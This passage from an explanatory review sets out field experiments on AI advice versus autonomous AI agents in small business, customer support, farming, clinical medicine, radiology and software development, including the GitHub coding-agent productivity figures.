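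GPT-4 is now an old model. The researchers had instructed it to learn about each business before making suggestions, but it answered the milk seller's first question with five suggestions and no questions. A newer model might do better, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with one. The researchers also suggest giving the adviser a business's accounts and other data so that it can leave out advice that doesn't fit.

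### Suggested replies for customer-support staff

The weakest workers gained the most in a study of technical support at a large American software company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions by online chat. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. Only the workers could see the suggestions, and they could edit or ignore them.

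The assistant raised the number of problems each person resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The gain was 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced staff, and 36 per cent for the least skilled fifth. The most skilled fifth did not resolve significantly more problems per hour. They worked slightly faster by some measures, but resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and had slightly less satisfied customers.

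These figures come from a gradual rollout, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, in which managers chose who got the assistant first, not from a fully randomised experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared people who already had the assistant with people who didn't, after allowing for each person's usual performance and length of service. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 people. The researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the people who got the assistant in the pilot with all the other staff, and found similar gains.

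Advice helps quickly in this job because each suggestion is a complete reply that the worker can read and send in seconds. The customer's response soon shows whether it helped. Workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for those who followed the fewest. Part of that difference may exist because people follow more suggestions when the suggestions suit their work.

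Even so, each chat took most of the staff time it had taken before. Before they had the assistant, staff handled 2.4 chats an hour, sometimes several at once, so each chat took about 25 minutes of a person's time. The assistant let them handle 0.37 more chats an hour, which reduced the time per chat to about 22 minutes. An AI that could handle every chat alone would save those 22 minutes too, more than six times what the advice saved.

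The GPT-3 assistant was probably far from able to do that. Staff followed only 38 per cent of its suggestions on average, and in a typical hour it offered none in 30 to 40 per cent of chats. Some of the suggestions staff ignored may have been good, but the study couldn't test this because the assistant never sent a reply itself.

Workers also seem to have learned from the advice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how people worked when the assistant broke down. Those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared among people who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise. If the effect is real, comparing an adviser with an agent on output alone would miss part of the adviser's value, at least for a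 company that still needs skilled staff.

These results match Ide and Talamàs's prediction that the least knowledgeable people gain most from advice, while the Kenyan results contradict it. Differences between the two jobs could explain this. The support assistant was trained on thousands of conversations about the same software, and workers could see within minutes whether a reply had solved the problem. The Kenyan adviser had only the information each owner typed, and an owner who cut prices might wait weeks to find out whether the extra customers made up for the lower prices. A support worker with poor judgement can do well by sending whatever the assistant suggests, but a shop owner can't follow 15 suggestions at once and has to choose among them.

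### Advice that takes longer to carry out

People may also do nothing with advice, especially if they didn't ask for it and acting on it takes days. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment on scientific preprints that were posted online in the first half of 2024 and had not yet been revised. The researchers randomly chose some of the papers in each of 150 fields and emailed their authors a private link to AI-generated feedback. In the short term, authors revised 4.4 per cent of these papers and 3.9 per cent of the rest.

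That is a relative increase of about 13 per cent, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers. The figure includes everyone who received the email, whether or not they opened the link, so it reveals little about the quality of the feedback. An agent that drafted the revisions would save authors much of the work, but it would not help with authors who never opened the email unless it could also publish changes to their papers without asking.

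Farming advice is a harder case because almost all the work of following it is physical. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) combined the results of programmes in sub-Saharan Africa and India that sent farmers information by mobile phone. On average, the programmes raised yields by 4 per cent and the odds that farmers would use recommended products, such as fertiliser, by 22 per cent.

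The second figure, a 22 per cent increase in the odds, can mean only a small rise in the number of farmers who follow the advice. In slides for a talk, Kremer (2021) gives the example of lime, which farmers in East Africa can spread on acidic soil. Only 3 to 10 per cent of them used it without the messages. Raising the odds by 22 per cent would bring those shares to about 3.6 and 11.9 per cent, which is at most two more farmers using lime for every 100 who got the messages.

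The messages are still excellent value because they cost so little. Kremer puts the benefits at about nine times the costs. But the total gain can be small even when that ratio is high. If a set of messages costs 10 cents and adds 90 cents to a farm's income, it is worth sending, but the farmer is only 90 cents better off.

The results also vary between trials. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2019) reports that text messages raised yields by 11.5 per cent among small-scale sugar cane farmers in Kenya. The gain was concentrated among farmers who had no training in growing crops and little contact with the sugar company's staff. When the researchers repeated the trial, the messages had no significant effect on yields.

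*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on six East African experiments, discloses that Kremer sits on the board of PxD, which provides digital advice to farmers and helped to fund the research. He received no payment from PxD.

None of this research used an AI agent, but it gives some idea of what one could add. An agent could compare lime prices, place the order and arrange delivery, which would help farmers who want lime but can't easily get it. Somebody would still have to pay for the lime and spread it on the field. An agent would also do little for farmers who read the message but didn't believe it.

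### Help with carrying out the advice

David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people make better use of AI advice. An experiment that began in Indian textile factories in 2008 tested more intensive help, without any AI. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues published the original results in *Does Management Matter?*, and Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the factories in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018).

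The study covered 28 plants near Mumbai, owned by 17 firms with about 270 employees each. The researchers hired a large consulting company to improve the plants' management:

1. For one month, consultants examined each plant in the experiment and recommended changes. Both the treated plants and the control plants received this diagnosis.
2. For the next four months, consultants worked with managers at the treated plants to put the changes into practice. The control plants had to do this on their own.
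3. The consultants then collected data from both groups until November 2011 and gave them a little further advice, mainly to keep them involved.

The recommendations covered 38 common practices, such as analysing defects and tracking stocks of yarn. The control plants received advice and were left to carry it out.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and four months' help |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of the practices adopted by 2010 | 12 points | 38 points |
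| Part of the rise still in place in 2017 | 4 points | 21 points |
| Consulting cost per plant, at reduced rates | $20,000 | $75,000 |

The treated plants produced 9.4 per cent more than the control plants and were 16.6 per cent more productive. Bloom and colleagues estimate that this added about $325,000 a year to each plant's profits, roughly doubling them. Based on Innovation Growth Lab's cost figures, the extra $55,000 of consulting would have paid for itself in about two months.

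These are large gains from help added to advice, although the sample was small. The diagnosis was also of some use, since more than 100 other plants in the area did not, on average, change their practices over the same period. But the experiment had no randomly chosen group that went without a diagnosis, so it can't show how much the diagnosis alone raised productivity.

The 16.6 per cent does not isolate the value of execution, because the treated plants had consultants for five months instead of one. They therefore also got more advice, and it was better suited to their problems as they arose. Many directors were sceptical at first. Consultants won them over by trying the easiest changes in one part of a factory and showing them the results.

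The best evidence that persuasion mattered comes from plants where the consultants didn't work. Some of the treated firms owned plants outside the experiment, five in total. Adoption in these plants rose by 17.5 points, more than in the control plants after their diagnosis, because executives copied what they had seen working. These firms could evidently make many of the changes without outside help once they believed in them. Bloom and colleagues concluded in the original study that firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information.

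Lack of time mattered more later. By 2017, the treated plants had lost about 40 per cent of their original improvement and the control plants about two thirds. Plants were more likely to have dropped a practice if their manager had changed or the firm's directors were busy. An AI agent that kept stock records and flagged defects itself might have sustained some of these practices. Even without one, workers in the treated firms were still 35 per cent more productive than those in the control firms.

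*Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) compared advice with having someone else do the work. The experiment randomly assigned small firms in Nigeria to different kinds of help with finance and marketing. Some owners received training, and others worked with a business consultant. A third group hired a worker with the right skills, and a fourth outsourced the tasks to a professional.

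Hiring a worker or using an outside professional produced better results than training the owner. According to a summary in the AEA RCT Registry, a database of economic experiments, hiring and outsourcing both did at least as well as consulting at half the cost. Firms that brought in skills this way did better digital marketing and introduced more new ideas, and their sales and profits grew faster over two years.

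The comparison with training supports the critics of advice-only AI, because a busy owner gains more from hiring a marketer than from learning marketing. The comparison with consulting supports them less, because although consultants cost twice as much as marketers, the summary includes no claim that they achieved less. AI advice could also cost less than a marketer, as Holtz estimates that the Kenyan adviser cost only a few dollars per owner once it was built. A hired marketer also brings judgement about what to advertise and to whom, so the experiment changed the knowledge available to the business as well as who did the work.

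### How a trial could measure the gain from autonomy

To measure the gain from autonomy, researchers would have to give the same AI to two randomly chosen groups and let it act in only one. Outside software development, nobody appears to have published such a field trial. In their article on the Kenyan study, the researchers contrast their adviser with an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 full control of a small vending business in its San Francisco office. The model sold goods at a loss and gave some away. That is a useful warning about agents of that generation, but the two studies involved different models, businesses and countries, so comparing them doesn't show whether Claude would have done better as an adviser.

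The Kenyan experiment would have needed at least one more group, and preferably two. In the first, the AI would carry out whichever suggestions the owner chose, by messaging suppliers or posting advertisements. This would measure the value of faster execution with the owner's judgement unchanged. That value might well be negative for the weaker half of the businesses, since they could run more unprofitable discounts. In the second, the AI would also choose among its own suggestions, which would test whether its judgement was better than the owner's.

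Such a trial would have to be large because small businesses' profits vary so much. If the results were as noisy as those in Kenya, researchers would need about 1,900 owners, split between an adviser and an agent, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference in profits. A customer-support company could run a cheaper trial because it already records the outcome of every chat. It could randomly decide for each chat whether a member of staff approves each reply or the AI sends it directly.

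## Medical tests of whether people use correct advice

Advice can lose its value before anyone acts on it, through failures of uptake: a patient leaves out a symptom, misreads the answer or decides to ignore it. In a failure of execution, someone accepts the right advice but doesn't carry it out properly, perhaps because the pharmacy has run out of the drug. An AI agent could help with execution while leaving every decision to people, but it could prevent them from misreading or overruling its advice only by making the decision itself.

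Field experiments on businesses usually measure sales or profits, which combine the effects of the two kinds of failure, as in the study of Kenyan entrepreneurs. Many medical tests stop once the person has named a diagnosis or chosen a treatment, so execution cannot explain any value lost by that point.

### A chain of four steps

Suppose an AI gives patients correct advice 95 per cent of the time. Patients understand 70 per cent of the correct advice, accept 80 per cent of what they understand, and properly carry out 90 per cent of what they accept. The advice then leads to the right action in 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 of cases, or about 48 per cent. The rates multiply, as in O-ring production, so patients lose more than half of the possible benefit even though each step succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time.

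| Step | Success rate | Final result if failures at this step halve |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives correct advice | 95% | 49% |
| The patient understands it | 70% | 58% |
| The patient accepts it | 80% | 54% |
| The patient carries it out properly | 90% | 51% |

Halving the misunderstandings adds about 10 percentage points, eight times as much as halving the AI's mistakes. It is probably also the cheapest improvement, because a developer can make the answers clearer once for all patients, while helping patients carry out the advice often takes someone's time for each patient. An agent that perfectly carried out all the advice that patients accepted would raise the result to only 53 per cent.

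This calculation doesn't account for patients who would have done the right thing without advice, or for the benefit of rejecting wrong advice. A patient who rejects a fifth of an AI's suggestions may be stubborn or may be good at spotting its mistakes.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the first half of this chain on 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Each participant read one or two of them, chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers scored these answers using lists of relevant conditions that four other doctors had drawn up.

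The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which another AI played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
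|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People in the control group chose the right course of action about as often as those with a model, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model named one, for example, nearly half of the control group would have done so.

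On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when they were given the whole scenario, but in only about 69 per cent of conversations with users. The drop from the conversations to the users' final answers was larger. Users often left the relevant conditions out, and only about a third of their answers included one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. The models also caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

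Users also had to work out which of the models' suggestions were relevant. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were relevant. Of the conditions that users listed at the end, 39 per cent were relevant, which is hardly better than a random selection from the models' suggestions. A doctor who mentioned two or three possibilities would normally explain which was the most worrying.

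The models' advice was also worse than their score of 95 per cent suggests. For a patient, the name of the condition matters less than whether to call an ambulance, and the models on their own got that decision wrong 44 per cent of the time. If people had always followed the advice, their decisions would have improved by about 12 percentage points, not 60.

These were 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether ordinary users will benefit. The participants were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. Real patients may be more careful, or too frightened to think clearly, and they can answer questions about pain that a written scenario doesn't mention. Nobody in the study had to travel to a hospital or pay for treatment, so the study didn't test whether people would carry out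 the advice.

People with some medical training can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, reports that those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85 per cent of the students with a model and none of those without made the correct diagnosis. Medical students presumably know which facts to give the model and can tell which of its suggestions fit the case.

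### Warnings for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI advice with real patients. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised practice, use a tool called AI Consult. GPT-4o checks their notes in the background as they write and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that clinicians must acknowledge, but they still make every decision.

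*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the signals. For the other half, the tool ran without showing them, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the signals.

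In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis, 13 per cent fewer in treatment, 32 per cent fewer in taking the patient's history and 10 per cent fewer in choosing tests.

The benefits were much smaller in the first month, when clinicians had some training but little further encouragement. Penda's managers noticed that clinicians with the tool were leaving almost as many red warnings unresolved as those who couldn't see them. The managers checked the warnings and found that most were good. They then chose respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their use of the warnings compared with their peers'. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some patients had collected their medicine before the warning appeared.

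| Measure | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% | 13% |
| Visits with an unresolved red warning, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% at the start | 20% |
| Visits with an unresolved red warning, clinicians without it | 35–40% at the start | 40% |

The reduction in treatment errors therefore roughly tripled with the same AI model. The improvement can't all be attributed to the coaching, because engineers also made the tool faster during the first month and clinicians had time to get used to it. The estimates for the two periods are also imprecise, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

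The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and still found them in about 49 per cent with it. But they judged only the written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. The raters also often disagreed about what counted as an error.

The advice also took up clinicians' time, as critics of advice-only AI would expect. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those rates, a clinician who could see 30 patients a day without the tool would see about 24 with it.

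Patients reported much the same results in both groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study, and its authors included staff from OpenAI and Penda.

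### A trial that measured patients' health

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a second randomised trial at Penda between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and for 2.0 per cent of the others.

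After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result slightly favoured the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The quality of the notes clearly improved. The odds that experts would judge the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 70 per cent higher with the tool.

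Because the failure rate was low, even a perfect tool or a perfect agent would have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. In the earlier study, AI Consult prevented treatment errors in about 72 of every 1,000 visits. Most of those errors would evidently not have caused a treatment to fail within two weeks, although some, such as failing to treat high blood pressure, could do harm years later.

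Two weeks is also too short, and 9,347 patients too few, to measure the value of rare discoveries. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect that may require surgery. Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her catch something she would have missed on any other day. The advice could be worth a great deal in this case, but people still had to use the stethoscope and prescribe the medication, and would have to perform any operation.

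Running the model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The researchers calculated the saving after the trial and didn't include the full cost of owning and maintaining the system.

The trial also measured uptake directly. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's responses that came with red warnings and rated 92 per cent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of these cases, partly followed it in 57 per cent and didn't follow it in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28 per cent of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool.

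Some of this could be a failure of execution. A clinician may agree that a patient needs a test but be unable to provide it, or the patient may refuse to pay. In the earlier study, one clinician asked that the tool recommend locally available drugs and treatments. An agent could order a missing drug, but changing the recommendation would often be quicker.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's estimates

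The Penda trials don't show how clinicians weighed the AI's opinion against their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who examined chest X-rays from 324 patients. They saw some X-rays alone and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimates of the probability of disease, or both.

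The researchers compared each answer with the average judgement of five experienced specialists. The AI, an image classifier that saw only the X-ray, was more accurate by this standard than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists' own estimates moved 18 per cent closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Its estimates helped when it was confident that a disease was absent, but made the radiologists less accurate when it was unsure.

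Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = d × log(radiologist's own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the patient had the disease than if they didn't. For someone who weighed new evidence correctly, b and d would both be 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

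Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of disease, and the AI's estimate is nine times as likely in a patient who has the disease as in one who doesn't. If that evidence is new, the radiologist should raise the probability to 90 per cent. With the estimated weights, the probability rises only to 64 per cent.

Radiologists also tended to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same image they were reading. If the estimate reflected only a shadow that the radiologist had already considered, the probability should stay at 50 per cent, but the radiologist would still raise it to 64. This second mistake explains how extra information could make people less accurate.

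The researchers found that, because of these mistakes, the best system would usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see the AI's estimate. For one type of lung abnormality, if missing it is harmful enough, the system should involve radiologists in about 51 per cent of cases. It would make fewer harmful mistakes than unassisted radiologists and save about $4.90 of the roughly $10 that radiologists' time costs per patient.

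If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, however, many more patients would get the best diagnosis from a radiologist with AI. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI had no access to, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. A newer AI that could read the history might do better alone, though it might also give better advice.

### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly evidence about advice.

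People with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One of the experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

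Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the result is now mainly historical. But *AutoAnalysis (2026)*, an automated review that adds new studies as they appear, finds the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of more recent experiments. People with generative AI did better than people alone, but not as well as whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The review also found better results where people and AI divided the work.

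*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using AI did not always outperform AI alone, but described the evidence as preliminary.

Reviews that require a score for AI alone have to leave out tasks that AI can't do alone, such as examining a patient's abdomen, so they include few of the cases where people have most to contribute. Even where AI alone scored highest, it usually only gave an answer. Its advantage therefore shows what might be gained by letting it make the decision, but not by letting it act.

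### Taking the decision away or improving the advice

In the four-step chain, an agent that carried out only the advice patients accepted would raise the result from 48 to 53 per cent. An AI that made the decisions but left people to carry them out would raise it to 86 per cent, and one that did both perfectly would raise it to 95 per cent. Most of the gain would therefore come from taking the decision away from the patient.

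If better explanations and training halved both misunderstanding and rejection, the result would be 65 per cent. That gain is much larger than better execution alone would bring, and the AI would need no power to act. Such improvements seem possible, since clinicians at Penda came to leave about half as many warnings unresolved. But their later behaviour, without extra incentives, suggests the support may have to continue.

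Better presentation doesn't always help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people explanations or the AI's level of confidence. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment on physicians in which the format of the advice made a large difference, but two of the formats, a standard answer and a list of possible diagnoses, brought gains of only 5.0 and 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Berger, Rieger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that people need help to learn from working with AI. Most one-off experiments give them little opportunity to learn.

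Another option is to combine separate opinions, so that no doctor has to decide how much to trust the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. This approach needs several opinions on each patient, which a busy clinic may not be able to get.

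Letting the AI decide would not supply the symptoms that patients leave out, and it would remove a check on bad advice. Experts rated 42 of the 1,000 red-warning responses at Penda as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an AI that carried out its own advice would have acted on all of them. Clinicians fully followed nine of the 42, partly followed 16 and didn't follow 17 (40 per cent). They didn't follow 22 per cent of the responses that experts rated as mostly or definitely safe, so they provided some protection against bad advice, but not reliably.

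Software could take some small actions to improve uptake of its advice without replacing anyone's judgement. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with a low oxygen level died after AI Consult had issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them. Software could have alerted a second clinician when nobody responded, although it couldn't have given the oxygen.

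## Software records as AI moved from suggesting code to writing it

Software development comes closer than any other field to a natural test of the gain from autonomy. Between 2022 and 2025, programmers went from AI that suggested the next few lines of code, to agents that edited files while the programmer watched, to agents that worked alone and returned a finished change. Programmers keep their work in systems that log every change, so researchers can compare a person's output before and after they adopted each tool. But the AI models also improved as they gained autonomy, and programmers chose which tools to use.

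### Three generations of coding tools

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, came out in June 2022. It proposed code as the developer typed, like autocomplete on a phone. This was close to advice, because the developer accepted or rejected each suggestion. But accepting one put finished code into the file, so Copilot also did some of the execution. An advice-only tool would have explained what to write and left the developer to type it.

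The second generation arrived in early 2025. A developer describes a task, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and fixes what fails. The developer watches and approves the changes. The third generation followed in May 2025. These agents work alone on a remote computer, sometimes for long periods, and return a complete change for someone to review. Researchers call the two kinds synchronous and asynchronous, though "supervised" and "autonomous" are plainer terms. Some products now work both ways.

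This sequence doesn't include chatbots, although they are closer to pure advice than autocomplete is when a developer asks for help and then edits the files by hand. Researchers can't easily tell when a developer started using a chatbot for code, because people use chatbots on many websites and for many purposes.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. Demirer also worked on the chaining model, in which AI saves more time when it can complete several steps before anyone reviews them.

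Developers using GitHub save related changes as a "commit", then submit one or more commits as a "pull request" for colleagues to review before the changes join the main version. Each project has its own repository, and its owners occasionally package a version for users as a "release".

The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had made a similar number of commits and was active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately. They then measured how much each adopter's weekly output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption and compared that with the matched developer's change.

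| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

Each column gives the extra output from that generation of tools, so Demirer and colleagues add the columns. Commits rise by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent when supervised agents are added, and 180 per cent with all three generations. With all three, projects rise by only about 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

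The 741 per cent rise in lines of code is for the supervised agents alone, as IT Brew correctly reported. Across all three generations, the number of lines changed rises more than sixteenfold. Lines are the least meaningful measure in the table, though, because agents tend to write longer code than people do.

The 30 per cent rise in releases consists of 10 points from autocomplete and 20 from supervised agents. Autonomous agents add nothing because they can't publish a release themselves. But if an autonomous agent helped a developer finish a version sooner, that release probably counts towards the supervised agents' 20 points, since the supervised-agent group also includes people who used autonomous agents.

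### How much of the gain came from autonomy

If all the tools had used the same AI model, these figures would give a rough estimate of the gain from autonomy. Releases would be 10 per cent above their original level with autocomplete and 30 per cent above it with supervised agents, so letting the AI act would have raised them by about 18 per cent.

But the Copilot of 2022 used a much weaker model than the agents of 2025, and better models alone can raise output. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits was fairly stable while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the company's leading models, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. Better suggestions would therefore presumably have produced some of the 18 per cent too.

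The gain in releases also varied widely between products, from 29 per cent for Claude Code to 1 per cent for GitHub's supervised agent and 0.2 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. The average was 20 per cent mainly because of the gains among users of Claude Code and GitHub's autonomous agent. The researchers don't list the autonomous agent's figure separately, but it must be about 28 per cent if every developer counts equally.

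Codex comes closest to holding the AI's knowledge fixed, because the same people could use the same company's models in both ways. Their own pull requests rose by 62 per cent, and the agent's added another 80 per cent of the original number. This brought the total to about 2.4 times its earlier level, with the agent accounting for more than half of the increase. Yet the number of releases hardly changed, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

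Claude Code's larger gain doesn't show that it is the better tool. People used it mainly by typing commands, which may have attracted more skilled programmers. Releases also take time to prepare, and the gain was still growing during the study period.

### Why the gains shrink at each stage

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues assume that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new work, such as organising or reviewing the code. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of A and the new work stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

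[θA^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − θ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code makes up for a shortage of the other work. The researchers fitted both values to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit for θ was 0.75, so a 1 per cent increase in one stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 0.75 per cent. They estimated σ at 0.25, which means code and the later work are strong complements. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

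| Stage | Gain predicted by the formula | Gain observed with autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5 per cent. Autocomplete had therefore already delivered nearly all the benefit that faster code-writing could bring, and the supervised agents' 20 per cent gain must have come partly from help with later stages.

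That help doesn't require autonomy. The researchers say a supervised agent helps with commits and pull requests by summarising changes or pointing out what a reviewer should look at, and an advice-only AI could do both. Autonomous agents create the pull request themselves, which probably explains why they increased pull requests by 72 per cent but commits by only 34 per cent.

The fit is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the researchers chose two numbers to match five results and assumed both were the same at every stage. They also assumed people don't use the time they save to work on later stages. If developers did use some of that time to review code, the true elasticity could be even lower, since part of the observed gain would come from the extra reviewing.

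### What the GitHub records leave out

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To test this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers who started using Docker made 23 per cent more commits in the long run. Docker may have caused some of that increase, but even if all of it came from busy people adopting new tools, it would explain only about a fifth of the 109 per cent increase for supervised agents. The autocomplete result is also fairly close to the 26 per cent gain found in earlier randomised experiments.

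The averages give a developer who makes one commit a week as much weight as one who makes a hundred. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active quarter. Weighting each group by its earlier output lowers the overall gain from 109 to about 70 per cent. For autonomous agents, the same weighting lowers the gain from 34 to about 11 per cent, because the most active quarter gained only 7 per cent.

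The data come from public projects, so they miss most software that companies write for themselves or sell. Demirer and colleagues checked one month of internal records and found that their method identified about a quarter of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, although those people did nearly three quarters of their agent work where the researchers could see it.

Releases are also hard to interpret. For each week, the researchers counted how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the previous 12 weeks released a new version. Someone who starts making small fixes to more projects will therefore get credit for more releases, even if none of those projects releases more often. With supervised agents, the number of projects people worked on rose by 26 per cent and releases rose by 20 per cent, so the wider spread of projects could account for much of the increase in releases.

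The release figures also exclude anyone whose projects had no releases in the weeks before adoption, which leaves only about 12 per cent of the agent users. If AI helped someone release a first program after years of unfinished ones, the figures would not include it. A release may be anything from a popular new app to a corrected spelling mistake.

### More apps but no more use

Demirer and colleagues tried to measure the software's value more directly by looking at four places where people download it. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New Android apps had been declining for years, but recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

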